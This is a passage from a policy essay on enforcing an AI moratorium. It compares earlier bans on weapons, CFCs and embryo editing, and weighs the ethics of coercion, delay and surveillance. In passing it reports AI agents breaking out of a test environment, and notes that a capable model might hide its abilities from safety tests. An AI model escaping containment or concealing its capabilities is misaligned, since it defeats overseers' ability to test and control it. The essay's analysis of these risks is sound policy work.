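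The loss of inspectors would be even more serious under an AI moratorium, because chips are easier to move and use in secret than a uranium enrichment plant. Iraq's experience also suggests that inspectors are hard to do without. Its secret programme ended after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors found and dismantled what the bombing had missed. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing those inspectors, an operation that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for protective actions. The inspectors left just before the bombing began and did not return for almost four years.

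## How have earlier bans on dangerous technologies been enforced?

Most bans on dangerous technologies rely on treaties that governments join by choice and on national criminal law. Iraq was an exception, because it had just lost a war and the Security Council could impose inspectors on it. Five bans of the usual kind are useful precedents for an AI moratorium: those on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, and on cloning people or editing the genes of future children.

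### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each member to pass criminal laws against the same activities and to apply them to its own citizens anywhere. A laboratory could escape ControlAI's draft UK bill by moving its whole project abroad, and a similar duty would close that gap.

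Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection. Only a three-quarters majority of the treaty's council can block one, whereas the MIRI draft would let the United States or China do so alone. By the mid-2020s, no member had requested a challenge inspection, although several had publicly accused others of violations. Governments seem to find the step too confrontational, and they might be similarly reluctant to request AI inspections.

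When the US Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention, it worried mainly about foreign inspectors in American companies and about whether the treaty would work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. It attached pages of conditions to its consent, none of them about criminal penalties. The law Congress then passed covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless it is intended for a peaceful purpose. Under the U.S. Code, an offender can be sentenced to any term of years in prison, or to life imprisonment or death if someone dies.

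Prosecutors used this law against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's car door handles and mailbox, once giving her a minor burn on the thumb. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and received six years in prison. In 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of the kind that states normally prosecute. The other three thought that the law plainly covered Bond's conduct, but that a treaty could not give Congress the power to punish it.

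An American AI law would probably survive that second objection. AI companies do business across state lines, so Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, which the court did not consider in *Bond*. The first objection matters more for the Sanders-Casar bill. If prosecutors charged a student for downloading a model with a "precursor" trait, a judge might well read the law narrowly to spare the student. Companies would then have to guess how far that reading extended, which is roughly what Justice Scalia complained of in *Bond*.

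#### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and gave them up for destruction. But its declaration was incomplete, as Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* explains, and government forces kept using sarin and chlorine. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had named the perpetrators of seven chemical attacks in the country.

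The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took eight years to suspend some of Syria's rights under the treaty. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that year and struck other sites with Britain and France in 2018, but Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

In May 2026, inspectors in Syria found dozens of chemical munitions that Assad's government had never declared, according to *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026). In August they confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, and in early November they found more suspicious equipment. The new government says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Nineteen of the 26 questions about the original declaration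 are still open. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Syria is preparing its first trial over the attacks, according to its UN envoy, and that Russia still disputes the findings against Assad.

Assad's government hid chemical munitions for more than eleven years, despite inspections and the surrender of many other weapons. A government that hid AI chips for just a few weeks might finish a forbidden training run.

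Russia has been even harder to punish. In September 2017 it announced that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Less than six months later, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian officials and imposed sanctions, but nobody has stood trial. Even so, by July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

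### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. The first strong evidence came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most of the victims had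 lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts misled them. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories, and nobody went to prison. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

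Many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he stopped believing this after touring former American weapons sites in 1991. His account suggests that inspections can reassure a country that its rival is complying, as well as expose cheating. That would matter in a race that each side runs mainly because it expects the other to.

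A secret AI research programme would look more like Biopreparat than a chemical weapons plant. It would have skilled people and ordinary equipment, with an innocent explanation for both. Investigators would again depend mostly on accidents and defectors.

### Nuclear weapons and the Khan network

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers from helping them do so. Inspectors check declared nuclear sites, and national laws restrict the sale of sensitive equipment. A network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, committed the most damaging violations of those export laws.

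A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons. After helping Pakistan to build a bomb, he and his suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in several countries. Western intelligence agencies watched the network for years before acting. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

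The network's members got off lightly:

- Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he spent five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.
- Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who managed much of the trade, spent four years in detention in Malaysia without a trial.
- Gerhard Wisser, an engineer in South Africa, received an 18-year sentence, all of it suspended.
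- Urs and Marco Tinner, Swiss engineers who had also worked for the CIA, received sentences of about four years and three and a half years. They had already served the time while awaiting trial.

These men faced serious charges, but their own governments or foreign intelligence services often had reasons to protect them. Switzerland destroyed many of the documents in the Tinner case, saying that the weapon designs among them were too dangerous to keep. A government that had recruited an informant inside a secret AI project might also prefer a quiet deal to a trial.

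Iran and North Korea kept what they had learned. In April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the five permanent members agreed, a similar resolution on AI could require every country, including those that had refused to sign a moratorium, to pass criminal laws.

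#### Is twenty years a nuclear penalty?

The twenty-year maximum sentence in Sanders and Casar's bill is five years below the federal minimum for building a nuclear weapon, although their summary describes it as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing one. Title 42 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without legal authority, and sets the sentence at between 25 years and life.

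Some related crimes carry a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011) sets this maximum for helping a "foreign terrorist power" with a nuclear weapons programme. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832* defines that term as covering only designated terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism. A separate section of Title 18 sets the same maximum for most offences involving nuclear material.

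| Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly helping to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| The same, with use or a threat to use the weapon | 30 years to life |
| Helping a terrorist organisation's or terrorism-sponsoring state's nuclear weapons programme | Up to 20 years |
| Stealing nuclear material, if nobody dies | Up to 20 years |
| Running a nuclear reactor or similar plant without a licence | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
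| Breaking the pause or prohibitions in the Sanders-Casar bill | Up to 20 years |

Congress created the 25-year minimum sentence in December 2004, ten months after Khan's confession. Until then, someone who helped to build a nuclear bomb faced at most ten years in prison, unless prosecutors could prove intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

The sponsors could defend their lower maximum of twenty years because the nuclear crime requires knowledge, while theirs includes recklessness, which usually deserves less punishment. Their harder problem is that one maximum covers very different conduct. If they are right about the danger, deliberately building a superintelligence is comparable to building a bomb, and twenty years is too low by nuclear standards. Training a large but harmless model during the pause is closer to running a reactor without a licence, for which twenty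 years is too high by the same standards.

### Ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. Unlike nerve gas, CFCs were useful to ordinary consumers. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a fund that paid for the change.

Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that stayed out could therefore lose its supplies and its customers. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, probably partly for this reason. Every UN member had joined by 2009. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadline, the members restricted its exports, and donors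 paid to close its CFC factories.

The most serious known violation of the ban on CFCs came to light because these gases mix into the atmosphere, where scientists measure them. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 5,000) since 2012, an increase of 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

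The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

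China inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some offenders. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of one company to ten months in prison. Global emissions had already fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the violation. The treaty imposed no penalty on China. Public evidence and pressure were apparently enough, because the Chinese government gained little from the money a few foam makers saved.

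Two features of this success would be hard to repeat with AI. Scientists reported the increase about five years after it began, which was soon enough to protect the ozone layer but would be far too late to stop a training run. The damage from violations was also proportional to their size. CFC-11 emissions peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so an extra 13,000 tonnes was less than 4% of the peak, small enough for the treaty still to work. An AI moratorium, by contrast, might fail completely even if it stopped 96% of attempts to build a superintelligence.

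### Human cloning and embryo editing

No worldwide treaty bans human reproductive cloning, but many countries treat it as a serious crime. The maximum sentence is ten years in Britain, fifteen in Australia and thirty in France. The United States has no federal ban, though some states have their own. Bans on editing the genes of embryos that will become children are almost as common. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such editing, and that none expressly allowed it.

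The best-known violator is He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher who said in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. His announcement came just after a journalist found his trial in a public register. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none had publicly raised the alarm. Scher and colleagues would rely heavily on researchers to report forbidden AI work, so the scientists' silence is discouraging.

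China had prohibited the creation of gene-edited babies in regulations dating from 2003, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, but no criminal law specifically covered it. Prosecutors charged the scientist He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019) reported that he received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague got two years, and another got a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court found that the three had knowingly broken national rules for fame and wealth, according to Chemistry World. All three pleaded guilty, and He Jiankui was free by April 2022, according to The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

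China has since made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, and no other scientist is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment. His punishment may have deterred others, but they also had little reason to copy him. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead, and a scientist who wants fame for the experiment has to reveal it. A company, by contrast, could make money from a forbidden AI model without revealing how it was trained.

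### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table compares the five technologies with AI. The entries are rough judgements, and those for AI would change as training became cheaper.

| Technology | Visibility of inputs | Civilian value | Capable actors | Gain to a lone violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Fairly low, since many ingredients have ordinary uses | None for the weapons, high for the chemicals | Most industrial states and a few private groups | Small against a well-equipped army, larger against civilians |
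| Biological weapons | Very low | None for the weapons, high for the research | Dozens of states and perhaps some private groups | Uncertain, since a disease may spread back to the attacker |
| Nuclear weapons | High, since bomb material is rare and hard to make | None for the weapons, high for nuclear power | Nine states have them and a few dozen could probably build them | Large, but rivals can still retaliate |
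| CFCs | Low at the factory, high in the atmosphere | High until substitutes arrived | Many chemical companies | Slightly lower costs |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Low | Small so far | Many fertility clinics and laboratories | Fame or fees |
| Advanced AI | High for large training runs, low for research | Very high | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Possibly enormous |

The nuclear comparison works best for inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few specialised plants, and inspectors can count them. But chips are already in lawful use all over the world. The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same, so an inspector can rely on an account of a country's uranium for much longer than on an account of its chips.

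Chemical weapons inspectors have the most relevant experience of inspecting commercial sites. They have to confirm that a factory is making pesticides, not chemical weapons, without revealing its trade secrets. Data centre inspectors would have a similar job. An AI moratorium could also copy the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members and its funding for poorer members. Both would be most persuasive to countries that import their chips and can't easily make their own.

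The comparison with AI is weakest on demand, because most of these bans forbade things that few people wanted. Generals often regarded chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, and President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, knowing that he still had nuclear ones. Almost nobody was trying to clone a person. CFCs were popular, but consumers did not mind which gas cooled their refrigerators, and DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the substitutes. The most capable general-purpose AI has no comparable substitute. Specialised systems can replace it for some uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but a company that wants one system to do most office work would have to go without.

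Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since many governments have wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned secret programmes under American pressure, which worked because they depended on the United States for their defence. Governments can therefore sometimes be persuaded to give up something they badly want, but persuading them has taken alliances, inspections and decades of effort. Even so, five countries outside the original five built a bomb, though one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. Even one such failure would defeat the purpose of an AI moratorium if it produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

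Supporters of a moratorium can reply that companies and governments want powerful AI that obeys them, so much of the demand would disappear if they came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Biological weapons lost some of their appeal because an army that releases a contagious disease may catch it. But germs had been making soldiers ill for centuries before anyone signed a treaty, while the belief that superintelligence would destroy its owner rests mostly on argument. Until more leaders accept that argument, a moratorium would have to suppress a technology that many of them expect to make them richer and safer.

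## Is it right to force people to forgo advanced AI?

Most of the people whom a moratorium would stop believe that they are doing something useful, and many of their customers agree. Governments that used inspections, fines and prison against them would need a moral justification as well as a workable method. The supporters' reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
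2. Nobody may impose such a risk without a sufficient justification, and the developers do not have one.
3. A government may use coercion to prevent the risk if the coercion is necessary and proportionate.
4. Milder means would fail.

Anyone who accepts all four should accept some coercion, but each measure still has to be necessary and proportionate in its own right. For example, someone could approve of cutting the power to a data centre and still reject life sentences for its engineers.

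### Can a disputed risk justify prison?

Hardly anyone outside a few companies and governments has had a say in whether to build superintelligence, so the lack of consent is fairly clear. The dispute is about how grave the risk is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that the present course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, including human extinction. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill partly because it considers many of the worst risks "speculative". Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no accident statistics to settle the matter, and it may seem wrong to imprison people based on an estimate that experts disagree about.

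A jury would decide whether the accused had exceeded a limit on training, and it would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. It would not have to agree on how risky the training was. The legislature would decide whether to forbid such training, and legislatures often act on disputed evidence. This makes the trial fair, but it doesn't show that the law is good.

Disagreement among experts also does not make a risk small. Suppose a legislator equally trusts two groups of experts, one that puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another that puts it at 0.1%. Her estimate should be the average, about 5%. She could treat the danger as negligible only if she were nearly certain that the pessimists were wrong.

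When nobody can give a precise probability for a danger, the philosopher Henry Shue thinks people should act without arguing about the exact odds if the danger meets three conditions. First, the possible loss must be massive. Second, people must understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions for that mechanism must be building up. Third, prevention must not cost too much. McKinnon (2017) adopts these conditions in *Endangering Humanity*.

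Superintelligence meets the condition in Shue's test about the size of the loss, but it is doubtful that anyone understands the mechanism well enough. McKinnon, a political theorist, lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory than for climate change. The events of 2026 have made parts of the mechanism easier to see. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But neither shows that a superintelligence would turn against people, or that it would succeed if it did. Supporters of a moratorium therefore can't use Shue's test to avoid the argument about probability.

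### An example with two probabilities

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that argument. Suppose that without a moratorium, superintelligence arrives soon and either kills all 8 billion people or works as intended. Suppose also that a moratorium delays it by ten years, and that safety research in that time halves the chance that it kills everyone.

The delay also means that people die whom superintelligence could have saved. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 620 million in ten years. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented half of those deaths, 310 million people would die because of a ten-year delay.

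If the chance of disaster is 10%, the moratorium reduces it by five percentage points and saves 400 million lives on average. But it also leads to about 280 million deaths on average, because without it the superintelligence would have had a 90% chance of working and saving 310 million people. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, the moratorium saves 4 million lives and leads to 310 million deaths. The lives saved equal the lives lost at a risk of about 7%. The legislator who settled on 5% would therefore vote against the moratorium if she counted only people who are alive now.

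She might also count the people who would never be born. If 100 million people were born every year for the next 10,000 years, extinction would prevent a trillion lives.

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Saved by the delay, living people only | Saved by the delay, with a trillion future people | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 50 billion | 280 million |
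| 0.1% | 4 million | 500 million | 310 million |

Counting future people lowers the risk at which the moratorium's gains and losses balance from 7% to about 0.06%. At a 10% risk, the moratorium is therefore worthwhile whether or not future people count, but at 0.1% it is worthwhile only if they do.

Philosophers call a view that considers only existing people "person-affecting" and one that includes all possible future generations "impersonal". Most people would think it wrong to bury waste that will poison someone in 500 years, which suggests that future people matter, but that example concerns people who will exist anyway. If humanity went extinct, future generations would never exist to complain of missing out on life. A developer facing prison might reasonably ask why the interests of people who may never exist should outweigh his freedom.

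The assumption that the delay halves the risk matters just as much. If ten years of safety research achieved nothing, the moratorium would postpone a disaster from superintelligence but save nobody from it, whatever its probability.

### Do developers have a good enough reason?

McKinnon argues that a danger as large as the one from advanced AI is not comparable to the ordinary risks that people impose on each other without asking. Every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian, and nobody thinks that driving requires the whole town's consent. But drivers endanger a few people at a time and are in danger from other drivers in return, whereas a handful of AI developers could endanger everyone, and almost nobody could endanger them in the same way.

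Developers could reply that everyone would share the benefits too. Bostrom supports them by rejecting the common claim that building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could be fatal, but who will die without it.

This is a fair point about the benefits, but it makes the lack of consent more awkward. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here 8 billion patients would have the same operation at once. They would not all choose the same date. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. A company has no obvious right to pick the date for everyone.

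Companies are also likely to choose the wrong date to deploy advanced AI. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If that is right, even a sane, well-informed developer who is afraid of dying could take a bigger gamble than humanity should.

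Developers' most common excuse is that someone worse would otherwise build superintelligence first. This may justify a company in continuing while its rivals do, but it is not an argument against a moratorium that stops them too. The excuse would remain reasonable if enforcement failed and the moratorium restrained only law-abiding developers.

### The cost of delay

ITIF argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that a ban would give up much of this because of predictions. It would rather continue safety research and testing alongside development. But it compares the benefits of existing AI, which it calls tangible, with the dangers of future systems. Under the MIRI draft treaty, most existing AI would remain available, with possible exceptions for new medical systems. People would lose the benefits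 of systems that nobody has built, and those benefits are speculative too. ITIF has a stronger argument when it says that China would not stop just because the United States did. If so, a purely American ban would impose the full burden of a moratorium while removing little of the danger, which would make its coercion hard to call proportionate.

#### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, makes a more detailed case about delay. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy compared with never launching it if:

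(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would give people very long lives. If it gave them only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A moratorium is usually a choice between sooner and later, and Bostrom has a formula for that too. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, the wait that gives living people the longest lives on average is:

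*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. If today's risk is 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so waiting is not worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it is 50%, just over nine years. Whenever waiting is worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

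Few people would be comfortable with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom suggests why in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he notes that hardly anyone would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he adjusts his model for this caution, the recommended waits get longer, though usually not by much. The model also leaves out future generations, and counting them changed the answer completely in the example above. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date.

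Critics think *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* will encourage recklessness anyway. One reader complained in the paper's online discussion that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the person-affecting view need not be correct on its own and might be one part of a more plausible ethics. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

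#### What the people who die waiting could say

Even if a moratorium saves lives on balance, someone who dies of cancer during it has a complaint. The government did more than fail to help, because it stopped other people from trying to. Police do something similar when they stop a driver who is rushing a dying passenger to hospital through a crowded market. They are right to stop him, but they ought to help him find another route. Likewise, a government that halted general-purpose AI would have a strong duty to permit safer medical AI systems and increase funding for conventional medical research.

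It would also have a duty not to prolong the halt without good reason. Bostrom warns that a brief pause might become a permanent ban. He thinks this is most likely under a strict international agreement, because AI development could not continue anywhere. The UK draft and the permanent parts of the Sanders-Casar bill would be bans from the start. Their supporters would have to argue that superintelligence will never be safe enough, or that a later legislature will repeal the ban once superintelligence is safe enough.

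Bostrom would prefer to develop AI quickly and pause briefly just before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, which is a good reason not to use up the available delay early. But developers would have to recognise the right moment, and a rival a few months behind would have to stop too. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle, so even his approach might need some enforcement.

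### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Enforcement could also reduce people's privacy and freedom. Bostrom's earlier paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers how much of both it might be right to give up. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

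Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

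Bostrom illustrates this with a different history of physics. Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or remove all the materials. Deterrence would fail too, because some people would not care about punishment. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people.

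The only general protection would then be to stop people before they acted. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. States would need watching as well, so he adds global governance strong enough to stop them from using or racing for the most dangerous technologies. He thinks AI is one of the technologies that might create such a race.

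He says that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build the Panopticon. He also admits the dangers. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever took power next could switch it on.

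One objection is that the hypothesis could justify surveillance indefinitely. A century without disaster would not refute it, since a technology that destroys civilization might still be discovered later. Bostrom's rule is that the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason it gives for surveillance. This helps a little, but nobody knows how to estimate that likelihood, and a government that wanted more surveillance for other purposes could choose a high figure.

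Surveillance might also be as dangerous as the threat it is meant to prevent. If a few people in every million are willing to destroy civilisation, some of them may get jobs running the surveillance system. Bostrom suggests designing it so that several independent parties must approve any search and see only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, but a determined government could presumably redesign the system or appoint all the parties itself.

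A third objection is that controlling dangerous materials is usually better than watching everyone. Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He warns that these would give only partial and perhaps temporary protection, and would fail against a weapon made of glass and batteries. But training advanced AI still takes large numbers of specialised chips, so for now AI is much closer to the nuclear weapons that exist than to the easily made ones Bostrom imagined.

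### Would a long moratorium need a police state?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that this advantage will not last. Chips get cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power. Much of that research needs only small experiments and the exchange of ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Every country would also be tempted to leave the agreement and become very rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less by becoming one. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he said he was uncertain. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* cites his essay and argues that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to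 an unacceptable level.

The usual reply, which is largely true today, is that inspectors can watch a few large chip sites without watching everyone. The MIRI treaty would leave alone anyone with fewer than 16 H100 chips, which includes almost every household and most businesses. Officials might also have to keep track of the tens of thousands of researchers able to do forbidden work, but even 50,000 would be only one person in 160,000. Those researchers would lose some privacy because of what they know, despite having done nothing wrong, so a fair system would compensate them. Even so, this monitoring would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

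The reply gets weaker every year. If a dangerous training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP now and the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, after ten years it would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about three weeks. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and the police might have to search homes. The treaty restricts research into efficient training to prevent this, but Barnett's point about speech applies to that restriction. His argument is therefore strong against a ban with no planned end but fairly weak against a moratorium of a few years.

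Barnett also allowed that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed this in 2023. Some supporters of a pause reply that people would abandon it long before they accepted a police state, so its main weakness is that it would end too soon. That seems likely in a democracy, but the argument is less reassuring about countries that already have extensive surveillance, because their governments could cite the moratorium as a reason for more.

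Inspections at the large sites could also harm privacy. If existing models became good enough to do forbidden research, inspectors would have to check how people used them. Many people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and reading those conversations would be a serious intrusion even if it happened in only a few buildings. Inspectors can check training without reading anyone's messages, so a moratorium that began before models could do such research could be less intrusive than one that began later.

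### Are milder means enough?

Coercion is needed only if some developers would not stop when asked. If the AI company DeepMind said in enough detail that it had suspended its most advanced work, one contributor to *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* would be about 75% confident that it had, but might not reach 95%. The same contributor expects some people to continue in secret and thinks that relying on companies' word alone would eventually be fatal. *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a pause that isn't enforced on the others mainly holds back the careful ones.

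This is a good case against relying on promises, but a government has many other options short of prison. It could make developers pay for the harm they cause, insure themselves against it, or pass safety tests before they get a licence. Barnett himself favoured compulsory insurance and licences over a long pause.

Compensation after the event is little use against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue and no insurer could cover the loss. Licensing is more promising, because a regulator that could tell safe systems from dangerous ones could license the safe ones without a complete halt. Supporters of a halt have to argue that no existing test can make that distinction reliably, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. Their case is strong at present, but it gives them a reason to support research into better tests and to end the halt if that research succeeds.

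Licensing would also require coercion, because someone has to stop developers who carry on without a licence. Withholding chips or ordering a data centre to shut down would usually be enough. Prison is easier to justify for people who defy such an order than for people who have not yet received one.

### Who deserves punishment if nobody has been hurt?

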